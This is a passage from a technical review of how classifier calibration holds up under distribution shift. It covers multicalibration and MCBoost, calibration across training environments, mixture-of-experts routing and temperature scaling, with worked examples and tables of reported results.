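For clip art, the sets have 98% coverage overall but miss one class four times out of five. Separate thresholds largely fix this, but they make almost no difference on a different dataset of human actions. For sketches, they improve the weakest class but reduce average coverage among the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%. An engineer can't tell beforehand from the source thresholds which of these outcomes to expect.

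Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) directly compare a change in class frequencies with a conditional shift in *Available Guardrails*. Their system sorts user requests by intent and answers only when its reliability score is high enough, aiming for at least 90% of its answers to be right. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they match none of the known intents.

When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, only 75.3% of the answers given under the old threshold were right. Reweighting with the true class ratios raised this to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. With estimated ratios, it answered 68.7% of requests and got 86.7% of those right, which is below the target. Reweighting is possible only because the calibration data already contain out-of-scope requests. They make up 6.25% of the study's evaluation pool, so a rise to 30% multiplies their share by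 4.8.

To create a conditional shift, Priye and colleagues turned a fraction of the confident correct answers into errors and left the requests unchanged, so the density ratios of the inputs contain no information about the shift. At a severity of 5%, after the system was recalibrated with new labels, 91.3% of its answers were right, but it answered only 51.7% of requests. At 10%, the method could not certify a threshold even with new labels, so the system answered nothing. Waiting for an alarm would not have helped much either, because a monitor that checked labels for 5% of requests detected a conditional shift of 2.5% within 2,000 checks in only 11.3% of trials.

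## Calibration within every group

Suppose half the patients in a training set are older and half are younger, and a disease affects 90% of the older patients and 50% of the younger ones. A classifier that gives everyone a probability of 0.7 is perfectly calibrated, because 70% of all patients have the disease. If the classifier is later used only on younger patients, its predictions will be 0.2 too high.

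If 90% of older patients and 50% of younger patients have the disease, a classifier that gives older patients 0.9 and younger patients 0.5 stays calibrated whether younger patients make up a tenth of later patients or all of them. The mix of groups can change in any way, as long as the rate of disease within each group stays the same.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced calibration within many groups at once as a requirement of fairness. In its example, a lender's algorithm gives every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability of repaying a loan, and so refuses members who would repay. The algorithm is still calibrated within the community if that probability equals the community's average repayment rate. To protect the members who would repay, the algorithm must also be calibrated within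 smaller groups in the community.

Let f(x) be the predicted probability of class 1, and let Y be 1 if the input belongs to class 1 and 0 if it does not. For a chosen collection of groups, which may overlap, there are two requirements of different strength:

- Multiaccuracy: in every group, the average of Y − f(x) is close to zero.
- Multicalibration: in every group, and for every output v, the average of Y − v over the group's inputs with f(x) = v is close to zero.

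Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.1 to one half of a group, where the true rate is 0.3, and 0.9 to the other half, where the true rate is 0.7. The average prediction and the average true rate are both 0.5, so the classifier is multiaccurate for this group. It is not multicalibrated, because each prediction is off by 0.2.

Definitions differ in what counts as "close". *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) requires the average squared gap within a group to be less than α divided by the group's share of the data. With α = 0.001, the typical (root-mean-square) gap can reach 0.045 in a group that makes up half the data, and 0.32 in one that makes up 1%.

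Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, replace groups with a class C of weighting functions. For every function c in C, they require

|average of c(x) · (Y − f(x)) on P| ≤ α

A group is the special case in which c(x) is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. Other functions can change gradually, such as a weight that rises with age. Kim and colleagues call this condition multicalibration, but they note that it is the weaker variant, often called multiaccuracy. The stronger variant applies the same limit separately within each interval of outputs, such as 0.8 to 0.9.

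### Why the guarantee carries over to Q

The link to distribution shift is that the density ratio w(x) is itself a weighting function.

1. Under covariate shift, as in the bound from overlap, the average of Y − f(x) on Q equals the average of w(x) · (Y − f(x)) on P.
2. If w belongs to C, multiaccuracy limits that average to α.
3. If w does not belong to C, take the function c in C that is closest to it. The average in step 1 is the average of c(x) · (Y − f(x)), which is at most α, plus the average of (w(x) − c(x)) · (Y − f(x)). Because Y − f(x) lies between −1 and 1, the added part is at most the average of |w(x) − c(x)|.

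The average error on Q is therefore at most

α + (average of |w(x) − c(x)| on P)

When only younger patients arrive, w is 0 for older patients and 2 for younger ones. For the classifier that always outputs 0.7, the average in step 1 is ½ · 0 · 0.2 + ½ · 2 · (−0.2) = −0.2, which is the error found above. For the classifier that gives each group its own rate, the average is zero. If some younger patients are also more likely to arrive than others, so that w is 1.9 for half of them and 2.1 for the rest, the closest function still equals 2 for all of them, and the error is at most α + 0.05.

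This limits the average error over all of Q, where errors at different outputs can cancel. Multicalibration extends the limit to each interval of outputs. If α = 0.01 and a fifth of the inputs from Q have outputs in some interval, the average output there differs from the observed frequency by at most 0.05. The classifier then approximately satisfies Dong and colleagues' expectation consistency condition for every shift whose density ratio lies in C. With two classes, its confidence is also calibrated. For example, a class-1 probability of 0.2 becomes the answer "class 0" with a confidence of 0.8, and that answer is right 80% of the time.

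Importance weighting requires an estimate of w for each new Q. Calibration within every group requires no data from Q, but the engineer must choose a class C broad enough to contain a good approximation to the eventual w. The permitted shifts S(P) are the covariate shifts for which C contains such an approximation. They exclude shifts to regions where P has no inputs, and the condition sets no upper limit on confidence.

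### Boosting towards multicalibration

An algorithm called MCBoost can modify an existing classifier until it meets the condition. Kern (2022), in *Universal Adaptability*, describes it as a loop:

1. Take any classifier and a set of labelled validation examples from P.
2. Let an auditor, a simple learning method such as a decision tree or a linear regression, search for the function c with the largest average of c(x) · (Y − f(x)).
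3. If the size of that average exceeds α, shift the predictions along c to reduce it and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the auditor can look at older and younger patients separately, α is 0.01 and every prediction starts at 0.7. Half the patients are older, with an outcome rate of 0.9, and half are younger, with a rate of 0.5. The older patients' gap of 0.2, averaged over all patients, gives a violation of ½ · 0.2 = 0.1. This exceeds α, so their predictions must rise. If each update closes half the remaining gap, four updates raise the older patients' predictions to 0.8875 and another four lower the younger patients' predictions to 0.5125. The remaining violations are then below 0.01, so the loop stops.

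Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, prove that the loop stops after a number of updates proportional to at most 1/α², because each update lowers the loss by at least a certain amount. For squared error, the number grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The number of labelled examples must be at least a constant times

(ln(B/δ) + V) / α²

where B is the number of updates and V is the VC dimension of the auditor's functions. With B = 100, δ = 0.05, V = 10 and α = 0.01, this is 176,000 times the constant. Doubling α cuts it to a quarter.

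When the loop stops, the guarantee covers more than the functions the auditor can produce in one step. It applies to any function h that sums of them can approximate. A rule with a single threshold takes two values, for example, but a sum of k such rules can take different values on k + 1 intervals. For each such h, Ye and Li show that the average of h(x) · (Y − f(x)) on P is at most

(2α/κ) · √(average of h(x)² on P)

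κ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how close the auditor is guaranteed to come to finding the worst violation. With α = 0.01 and κ = 0.5, a shift whose squared density ratio averages 3 produces an average error of at most 0.07. But κ is an assumption about the auditor. If the auditor misses a violation, the loop stops early, and the failure can't be detected from its output.

A further theorem, on calibration within groups after the shift, requires the classifier to be multicalibrated on P for products of density ratios and group functions. For example, to remain calibrated for women after a shift towards older patients, the classifier must be calibrated on P for women weighted by age. It must therefore meet many more requirements than there are groups.

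Kim and colleagues point out that multicalibration doesn't reduce accuracy in principle, since the true probabilities satisfy every version of it. It can reduce accuracy when data are limited. In Ye and Li's simulations, dividing the data into more groups and finer output intervals improved calibration but could slightly increase squared error. Too many updates also made the classifier fit noise, so Ye and Li recommend using cross-validation to decide when to stop updating.

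### Deaths and votes in US surveys

Kim and colleagues compare their method with propensity scoring, the standard statistical method for applying findings from one population to another. The propensity score is the probability that a person with given characteristics comes from the source population rather than the target, and it yields a density ratio for importance weighting. Kim and colleagues call a classifier universally adaptable if, for every target population, the error of its average prediction exceeds that of the reweighted estimate by at most β. They prove that a multiaccurate classifier is universally adaptable, with β equal to α plus the error in the best available model of the ratio.

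The test was to estimate what share of people die within 15 years. The source was a US health survey, NHANES, with 20,050 adults, and the target was another survey, NHIS, with 19,738. The source population was older, and 27.7% of it died, compared with 17.6% of the target. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points. "Reweighting" uses one propensity model for the whole population, and the last column shows the errors of a random forest (an average of many decision trees) after MCBoost.

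| Group | Share of source | True rate in target | Source average | Reweighting | Random forest | Forest with MCBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100% | 17.6% | +10.1 | +2.4 | +1.1 | +0.5 |
| Women | 53.3% | 16.5% | +8.6 | +2.4 | +2.4 | +0.9 |
| Hispanic | 28.6% | 10.2% | +8.2 | +1.7 | +2.9 | +1.6 |
| Aged 18–24 | 13.9% | 2.2% | +1.6 | 0.0 | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Aged 75 and over | 13.7% | 86.3% | +4.2 | +3.5 | +0.5 | +2.2 |
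| Other ethnicity | 1.6% | 9.0% | +6.7 | 0.0 | +3.5 | −2.1 |

MCBoost roughly halved the forest's overall error without any target data, and did better than reweighting, which did use target data. But the estimate for people aged 18 to 24 is still 79% too high, and MCBoost increased the forest's error for the oldest group. These are all errors in group averages, so they test multiaccuracy and provide little evidence about calibration at each predicted probability.

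In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues estimated the share of people who had voted in the 2014 midterm election, using 31,319 online interviews as the source and 20,000 interviews from high-quality surveys as the reference. To make the shift more extreme, they fitted a propensity model between the two and raised its odds to a power q, so that with q = 3, odds of 2 become 8. The bias of the uncorrected forest grew with q. With a linear auditor, MCBoost kept the error low, and its estimates varied less than those from reweighting. With a decision-tree auditor, the error stayed low when a tree had generated the shift but was considerable when a logistic model had. The auditor's functions must therefore be able to represent the shift, as the theorem requires.

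Later work applies the idea to other quantities. *HappyMap* (2023) extends it from population averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty. In 2025, Ye and Li adapted it to medical survival data, in which some patients' outcomes are still unknown when the study ends. They report that multicalibrated predictions did as well as reweighting, and often better.

### Counting with a language model

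Researchers often use a classifier to estimate how common something is, such as the share of political texts about immigration. The usual correction relies on the classifier's known error rates. Suppose it detects 80% of the relevant texts and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If it flags 35% of a collection, the corrected share is (0.35 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 36%. But if the new collection contains more texts of a difficult kind, the classifier may detect only 60% of the relevant ones. It would then flag 35% of the collection if the true share were 50%, and the corrected estimate would be 14 percentage points too low.

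Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, show that error rates can change in this way under covariate shift, and prove that multicalibration is sufficient for an unbiased estimate. In their simulation, standard methods became more biased as the shift grew, while a multicalibrated estimator's bias stayed near zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced bias when they estimated employment across US states from census survey data and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. They add that the calibration data should cover the main features on which the target populations may differ.

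### When rates within groups change

If the rate among younger patients rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a classifier that gives them 0.5 is off by 0.3, no matter how well it was calibrated on P. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) tested such changes in the outcome rates of demographic groups. The difference between the groups' average errors increased for every method, including ordinary training.

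*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) extends multicalibration to such shifts by letting the weighting functions depend on the label as well as the input. The class must now contain the joint density ratio Q(x, y)/P(x, y) of every permitted shift. Wu, Liu and colleagues prove that if the average squared violation is at most α for each function, no adjustment of the classifier's outputs, such as recalibration with new labels, can lower its mean squared error on Q by more than 2√α. The largest such reduction equals the average squared calibration gap, so 2√α also bounds that gap. For α = 10⁻⁶, the root-mean-square gap is at most 0.045.

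A classifier that satisfies the condition may not exist. Suppose that under one permitted shift all newsletters are spam, under another none are, and everything else stays the same. Whatever probability the classifier gives a newsletter, the share of spam among messages with that probability differs between the two shifts, so the classifier cannot be calibrated under both. This problem does not arise when the weighting functions depend only on the input, because the true probabilities then always satisfy the requirements.

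Even when a predictor satisfies the condition, it can be less accurate on P than one that doesn't. In an example by Wu and colleagues, a numerical outcome Y equals a cause X₁ plus noise, and a second feature X₂ equals Y plus more noise. If both noise terms have variance 1, the best prediction on P is the average of X₁ and X₂, with a mean squared error of 0.5. This average violates the condition for the weighting function Y − X₂. Using X₁ alone as the prediction satisfies the condition and protects against changes in how X₂ depends on Y, but it doubles the error to 1.

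Wu and colleagues also prove a stronger result for ordinary covariate shift. If the class of functions is rich enough, a multicalibrated classifier is nearly as accurate on Q as any classifier could be. But for a classifier with ten possible outputs to come within 0.03 of the lowest possible squared error, the theorem requires a tolerance α of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, which no realistic dataset could confirm.

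### Mixtures of calibrated experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that divides inputs into groups itself. A router assigns each input to one or more of several subnetworks, called experts. Even if every expert is calibrated on the inputs it receives, the whole model may not stay calibrated when the mix of inputs changes. *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift* (Wong, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) shows that this depends on the router.

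Under hard routing, each input goes to one expert, so the experts divide the inputs into groups. If every expert is calibrated on its own group, the classifier is multicalibrated for those groups, and it remains so under any change in how often the router chooses each expert. A shift within one group can still break calibration if the expert gives the same probability to inputs with different true rates.

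Under soft routing, the output is a weighted average of the experts' probabilities, so different combinations of weights and expert predictions can produce the same output. Suppose two combinations both produce 0.7, but the true rate is 0.9 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The model is calibrated if they are equally common, but if only the second remains, its output is 0.2 too high. These combinations act like the older and younger patients in the earlier example, except that the groups exist only inside the network. Wong and colleagues prove that the model stays calibrated under every change in the mix of combinations only if its output equals the true rate for each one. Calibrating the experts separately ensures only that the model's average output over all of P is right.

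They propose giving training examples more weight when the model's loss on them is high. Each example's weight is proportional to exp(η · loss), where η is a chosen constant. With η = 1, an example with a loss of 2.1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. They tested this on models with four experts. The table shows accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) on three kinds of data: CIFAR-10 photographs that people often disagree about, sketches (after training on other styles of image), and online comments that mention demographic groups, which the models classified as toxic or not.

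| Method | Disputed photographs: accuracy / ECE | Sketches: accuracy / ECE | Comments: accuracy / ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier | 64.8% / 27.6% | 63.7% / 21.7% | 86.7% / 10.5% |
| Mixture, ordinary training | 63.7% / 28.1% | 66.7% / 18.3% | 86.6% / 10.8% |
| Mixture, experts calibrated separately | 63.7% / 26.2% | 66.7% / 19.0% | 86.6% / 10.1% |
| Mixture, weighted by loss | 61.2% / 7.4% | 66.6% / 3.3% | 86.8% / 3.7% |

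Calibrating the experts separately hardly helped, as the theory predicts. However, a single classifier with no router was about as badly calibrated as the ordinary mixture, so routing cannot explain most of the error. Weighting by loss seems to correct a more general overconfidence on difficult inputs, but it raised the ECE on the full set of photographs from 5.5% to 9.0%. A variant that adds weight only to examples where the routing matters reached an ECE of 1.3% on the full set and 12.2% on the disputed photographs. Wong and colleagues expect soft routing to cause at least as much trouble in large language models, which have many more experts, but have not tested this.

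### A feature nobody recorded

Suppose the hospital never records age, and nothing else in the records distinguishes older patients from younger ones. The best possible prediction is then 0.7 for everyone. This prediction is multicalibrated for every function of the recorded features, but it is off by 0.2 when only younger patients arrive. The records look the same as before, but the rate of disease among patients with the same record has changed, so this is not a covariate shift in the recorded features.

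A feature related to the group removes part of the error. Suppose the records contain a guess at each patient's age group that is right 80% of the time in both groups. Among training patients recorded as older, the rate is 0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.82, and among those recorded as younger it is 0.58. If only younger patients arrive, the classifier gives a fifth of them 0.82 and the rest 0.58, for an average of 0.63. The true rate is 0.5, so including the guess reduces the error from 0.2 to 0.13.

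Ye and Li ran this test in simulations with five continuous features and two binary features that defined the groups. When the auditor's inputs excluded the group features, boosting hardly reduced the groups' average errors, even with flexible decision trees. When the inputs included them and the auditor treated each group separately, most combinations of classifier and auditor improved. More flexible auditors did better on shifts that followed curved boundaries rather than the predefined groups.

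Deliberately removing group information from a network's features can cause similar damage. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* examined training that makes these features look alike across demographic groups. The paper measured calibration with the recalibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated score and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. For the group with the lower outcome rate, the slope fell from 0.96 to 0.06 on Adult, an income dataset, and from 0.98 to 0.51 on a Dutch dataset.

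Free text may lack recorded features that could define groups. According to Ye and Li, the method in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* creates groups by clustering numerical representations of the text or by having a language model annotate it. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies multicalibration to the representations used by language models that judge other models' answers. Its theorem limits only biases recoverable from the representation, so it gives no guarantee for groups that the representation does not distinguish.

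### Groups too small to estimate

A recorded feature is of little use if very few training examples have it. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, 738 labelled examples from a group are enough to estimate its rate to within 0.05 with 95% probability. To estimate the rates of 1,000 groups that accurately, all at once, 2,120 examples per group are enough. The number of groups therefore matters less than their size. Collecting 2,120 examples from a group that makes up a thousandth of P means labelling about two million random inputs. Multicalibration with ten output intervals per group needs roughly ten times as many, if the group's inputs are evenly spread over the intervals.

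A fixed α does not protect small groups either. If Q contains only a group with share s under P, the density ratio is 1/s inside the group, and a limit of α under P becomes a limit of α/s on the average error under Q. With α = 0.01, the average error can be as large as 0.02 for a group that makes up half the data and 0.2 for one that makes up 5%. For a group of 1%, the limit is 1, the largest error possible. In the mortality study, about 310 people, or 1.6% of the source, were of "other" ethnicity. MCBoost's estimate for them was 23% too low, and the estimate from reweighting with a separate model for each group was 40% too low.

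An engineer can merge a small group with a larger one, but this may recreate the original problem. Suppose 20 patients with a true rate of 0.5 are merged with 180 patients with a rate of 0.9. The combined rate is 0.86, which is off by 0.36 if only the smaller group arrives later. An estimate from the 20 patients alone would typically be off by about 0.11, so it is better to estimate their rate separately. If the smaller group's true rate were 0.85, the combined rate would be off by only 0.045, while a separate estimate would typically be off by 0.08. The engineer can usually tell which case applies from twenty examples, but often not from three, and the probability assigned to the group then depends mainly on how similar the engineer assumes it is to the others.

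## Training data from varied environments

Calibration within groups fails when the relation between a feature and the label changes. If the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, an engineer can observe some of these changes before deploying the classifier.

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder et al., 2021) describes a classifier that assigns a 0.9 probability of illness to some patients in each of two hospitals. In one hospital, 85% of those patients are ill, and in the other 95% are. If each hospital contributes the same number of these patients, the classifier is perfectly calibrated at 0.9 on the pooled data. But the actual risk for patients with that score differs between the two hospitals, and it may be different again in a third.

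### Spurious and invariant features

A feature is spurious if the probability of the label given that feature differs between environments, and invariant if it stays the same. In Wald and colleagues' example of lung cancer, smoking is an invariant feature because its effect on cancer does not depend on the hospital. The signs of disease visible in an X-ray are also invariant. The marks that technicians put on X-rays are spurious because one hospital's technicians may mark only suspicious scans, while another's mark every scan.

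A classifier is calibrated on every environment if, for every output v and every environment e,

Pr(class 1 | the output is v, the environment is e) = v

Invariance is a weaker property than calibration in every environment. It requires only that, for each classifier output, the probability of a positive label be the same in all environments. If 80% of patients with an output of 0.9 are ill in every hospital, the classifier can be invariant, but it is miscalibrated. Wald and colleagues prove that a single recalibration function can correct an invariant classifier in all environments without raising its squared error in any of them. In this example, the function replaces 0.9 with 0.8. No such function exists if 85% of patients with an output of 0.9 are ill in one hospital and 95% are ill in another.

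A classifier that is calibrated on each of several environments is also calibrated on any mixture of them, just as a multicalibrated classifier is calibrated on any mix of its groups. This argument does not cover a new hospital with its own way of marking scans, because its data is not a mixture of data from the training hospitals.

### Enough environments to rule out spurious features

To go beyond mixtures, Wald and colleagues restrict the form that environments can take. Class 1 is equally common in all of them. Within each class, the features follow a Gaussian distribution. The invariant features have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean and covariance of the spurious features depend on the environment. The classifier is linear, meaning that it converts a weighted sum of the features to a probability with a fixed function.

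One theorem shows that a linear classifier calibrated on more than 2d training environments in general position, where d is the number of spurious features, must give all of those features zero weight. The classifier is then calibrated on every environment of the same form, however far the spurious features shift. For example, 21 environments are enough for 10 spurious features, and 201 are enough for 100. Unlike the bounds based on overlap, this guarantee does not require a bounded density ratio.

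The proof compares what the same weighted sum z implies in different environments.

1. In environment i, z follows a bell curve within each class. Measured from the midpoint between the classes, its mean is m_i in class 1 and −m_i in class 0, and its variance is s_i² in both.
2. The log odds of class 1 given z are then 2z · m_i/s_i², plus a constant that is the same in every environment.
3. Calibration on every environment requires the same z to imply the same odds everywhere, so m_i/s_i² must be equal in all of them.
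4. A spurious feature with a nonzero weight changes both m_i and s_i². These changes can cancel out in a few environments, but not in more than 2d environments in general position.

An example with two hospitals shows the cancellation. Suppose the classes are equally common and an invariant feature has a variance of 1 and a mean of 1 in class 1 and −1 in class 0. A spurious feature has class means of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1 in hospital A, and means of 2 and −2 and a variance of 2 in hospital B. For a classifier that adds the two features, the sum has a class 1 mean of m = 2 and a variance of s² = 2 in A, and m = 3 and s² = 3 in B. The ratio m/s² is 1 in both, so the classifier can be perfectly calibrated on A and B despite relying on the spurious feature. In a third hospital, where the spurious feature has means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 2, m is −1 and s² is 3, and only 32% of patients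 with an output of 0.9 belong to class 1.

Training data from a third hospital can prevent this. If the spurious feature there has a variance of 1 and a mean of 0 in both classes, the ratio for the same classifier is 1/2. The ratios are equal in all three hospitals only if the classifier's weight on the spurious feature is zero.

General position describes how the environments must differ. With one spurious feature, each environment is a point whose coordinates are the feature's class-1 mean and its variance, and three environments are in general position if their points do not lie on a straight line. With more features, the means and covariances must vary in enough independent ways that no set of nonzero spurious weights can keep the ratio constant. Wald and colleagues prove that the exceptions have measure zero, so environments with randomly drawn parameters would almost certainly be in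 general position. Real hospitals are not random draws, though, and 21 hospitals that mark their scans identically provide no more information than one.

Fewer environments can be enough in simpler cases. If the spurious features are uncorrelated within each class and equally variable, d + 2 environments can suffice, or 12 when d is 10. For linear regression, Wald and colleagues also allow the distribution of the causal features to shift. With 5 causal and 10 spurious features, 11 environments are enough, under mild conditions, to ensure that a calibrated predictor gives each causal feature its true weight.

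### What else the theorem assumes

This theorem comes closer than the earlier results to basing a guarantee on a condition on the training data, because one of its premises concerns the number and variety of training environments. Its other premises are much harder to satisfy.

The classifier must be linear, because a nonlinear one might identify each training hospital from the background noise of its scanner and then apply that hospital's rule for interpreting the marks. Such a classifier could be calibrated on all 21 hospitals, or on 1,000, and still rely on the marks. Its behaviour in a new hospital would depend on how it classified the unfamiliar scanner.

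The features must also be Gaussian, because otherwise the single ratio m_i/s_i² does not determine the odds. For example, a feature that records only whether a scan has a mark is not Gaussian.

There must be no hidden variables, such as the unrecorded age in the earlier example. Collecting data from more hospitals may reveal the problem, but a classifier that uses only the records cannot correct it.

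The environment must not affect the label directly. A hospital with a stricter definition of the disease violates this premise, which causes a conditional shift. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) relaxes the premise by letting the rule for the label vary smoothly with the distribution of an environment's style features. If the rule's parameters change by at most 2 per unit of distance between those distributions, they differ by at most 0.2 between two hospitals whose distributions are 0.1 apart. The bound is too loose to help much in a hospital unlike any in the training data.

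The theorem assumes that each class has the same share in every environment, so it does not cover label shift. If half the patients in each training hospital are ill but a tenth are ill in a new hospital, only half of the new hospital's patients with an output of 0.9 are ill, even if the classifier uses only invariant features.

Like the earlier guarantees, this one needs a separate accuracy requirement, because a classifier that always outputs the overall rate of illness also satisfies the guarantee. The theorem also does not limit confidence, since a classifier that uses only invariant features can still be very confident on unusual inputs.

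### When calibration is only approximate

No finite dataset can confirm exact calibration, and a classifier with a small calibration error can still have a large spurious weight. For example, suppose the invariant feature is the same as before, and the spurious feature has a variance of 1 and class-1 means of 1, 1.05 and 1.1 in three training hospitals. These hospitals are in general position, so exact calibration on all three would require a spurious weight of zero. But a classifier with a weight of 1 on the invariant feature and 1.05 on the spurious one can have a calibration gap below 0.006 at every output in all three. At an output of 0.9, the gap is about 0.005, and an engineer would need roughly 14,000 patients with that output from each hospital to detect it. If the spurious feature's class-1 mean is −1 in a fourth hospital, only 49% of patients there with an output of 0.9 belong to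 class 1.

Wald and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only linear models and unlimited data, and say that it motivates their methods but does not fully justify them. In practice, the training environments must differ much more than general position requires.

Large networks pose a further problem because they can fit their training data perfectly. If a network answers every training example correctly with confidence near 1, its calibration error on those data is close to zero in every environment, whatever features it uses. In *Malign Overfitting*, Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove a related result for linear classifiers with more features than training examples. They construct cases with two Gaussian environments in which any method that fits all the training examples with some margin has, with at least 99% probability, an error of at least 50% in some environment of the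 same form. An invariant classifier that fits all the examples exists in these cases, but the data do not contain enough information to find it.

One remedy trains a separate classifier on half of the data from each of two environments, then uses the other half to combine the two classifiers under a requirement of invariance. Suppose the spurious feature has strength 1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. Subtracting half of the first classifier from the second cancels the spurious part, because 0.5 − 0.5 · 1 = 0, and leaves half of the invariant part. The second stage fits only two weights, so it is unlikely to overfit.

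In simulations, standard invariance penalties lost their advantage over ordinary training as the number of features grew, while the two-stage method stayed accurate. *Malign Overfitting* also tests the method on photographs of birds on land or water backgrounds. With 1,000 or more features, adding a fairness penalty to ordinary training no longer reduced the difference in missed detections between the two backgrounds. In the two-stage method, the penalty reduced this difference by an average of 20%, regardless of the number of features. Linear classifiers are a simplification, but the paper argues that methods that fail in this setting are unlikely to work in more complicated ones.

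### Coloured digits and real-world datasets

Wald, Feder and colleagues tested calibration across environments on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9. The dataset's creators coloured the digits red or green and made a quarter of the labels disagree with the digit. The colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that predicts from colour with a confidence of 0.85 is calibrated when the two training environments are pooled in equal amounts, but its confidence is off by 0.05 in each of them and by 0.75 in the test environment. A classifier that predicts from the digit with a confidence of 0.75 is calibrated in all three environments.

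The researchers trained 300 networks using three methods. The network with the best validation accuracy was right on 85.4% of inputs from the training environments but only 11.0% from the test environment. They then recalibrated the networks and chose the one with the lowest average calibration error among those above a chosen accuracy threshold. When the threshold was below 75%, the network chosen this way was right on 65.0% of test inputs. Test accuracy dropped sharply when the threshold was above 75%, because no classifier can reach that accuracy using the digit alone. An engineer who does not know this limit could easily set the threshold too high.

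They also used four datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts, and compared three methods. The first recalibrates a network's outputs on validation data pooled from all environments. The second chooses the recalibration that minimises the error in the worst environment. The third, CLOvE, retrains the upper layers with a penalty for calibration error in each environment. The table shows results for networks first trained in the ordinary way.

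| Test | Original | Pooled recalibration | Worst-environment recalibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour tissue, accuracy in a new hospital | 66.7% | 71.2% | 71.2% | 75.8% |
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 32.6% | 33.1% | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Toxic comments, average accuracy across groups | 63.7% | 77.0% | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Wealth from satellite images, correlation in new countries | 0.832 | 0.827 | 0.834 | not applicable |

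These figures show that the methods can improve accuracy on new environments, but they do not measure the calibration gap there. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from using separate environments. For tumour tissue, pooled recalibration did as well as worst-environment recalibration, and the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points over four runs. All three remedies also used labelled validation data that the original training did not. The tissue data come from four training hospitals, which would be enough for the theorem only if there were a single spurious feature.

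### A separate temperature for each input

*Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (Yu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) directly measures calibration in new environments. Ordinary temperature scaling fits one temperature to the pooled data, which can leave a network badly calibrated in individual environments. The paper's method fits a separate temperature in each training environment, then fits a linear regression that predicts the temperature from the features in the network's last hidden layer. Each new input gets its own temperature, and the method does not need to know which environment the input comes from.

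The table gives the expected calibration error for one network architecture, ResNet-50, averaged over environments. The data are photographs corrupted in various ways, microscope images of cells from different experiments, and landmark photographs from different users.

| Data | Known environments, one temperature | Known environments, predicted temperature | New environments, one temperature | New environments, predicted temperature |
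|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted photographs | 5.8% | 3.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Cells | 9.8% | 2.9% | 13.8% | 5.3% |
| Landmarks | 11.6% | 9.9% | 10.8% | 9.8% |

The improvement is largest for the cells, where the researchers fitted the temperatures on four experiments and tested them on 14 others. The corrupted photographs are a less demanding test, because the known environments include corruptions at severity levels 1 and 5 and the new ones contain the same corruptions at levels 2 to 4. Across the three datasets, predicted temperatures did better than a single temperature in more than half of the new environments and slightly worse in the rest.

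Yu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far, on average, the recalibrated confidence in a new environment is from the best achievable there. It adds up four terms:

- a weighted average of the corresponding errors in the known environments
- half the distance between the new inputs and a mixture of the known ones
- the joint error of the best single recalibration for both
- a term for sampling error

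If the first three terms are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, the bound is 0.08 plus the sampling term. Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the distance but not the joint error, as with the earlier bounds that contain a joint error.

### Later tests of the approach

Good calibration on known environments does not always carry over to new ones. Dong and colleagues measured a network's calibration error as 1.5% on the two collections of digits it was trained on and 16.2% on a third collection.

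Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*, tested a rule much like Wald and colleagues' selection rule on two image datasets. From each of 360 training runs, they kept the saved versions of the network whose accuracy on the training environments was within 0.5 percentage points of the best. They then chose the one with the best combination of calibration and loss, without recalibrating first. Compared with choosing by accuracy alone, this lowered their measure of calibration error in the new environment by only 0.24 points on a scale of 100. Accuracy there rose by 0.21 percentage points, which is compatible with no change. When they added a third dataset, 76 of the 540 choices reduced accuracy by at least one percentage point.

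Choosing a network by calibration alone was far worse. On one dataset, this rule selected the untrained network in 94% of runs, and average accuracy in the new environment was 2.6%. An untrained network can be well calibrated for the same reason as the classifier that always assigns confidence 1/K.

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) tests several versions of invariant risk minimization (IRM), which learns features that make the same final classifier best in every environment. On Colored MNIST, most versions had more consistent calibration than ordinary training. On three other image datasets, the variance of the calibration error across environments averaged 13.4 for ordinary training, 31.1 for standard IRM and 9.4 for a version that also compresses the features. All three methods had similar accuracy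 in the new environments, between 77% and 78%.

Training for the worst environment also does not replace calibration on each one. Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick (2024) prove in *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* that even the classifier that best minimises the highest loss over several distributions can have a different calibration error on each.

### Which environments to collect

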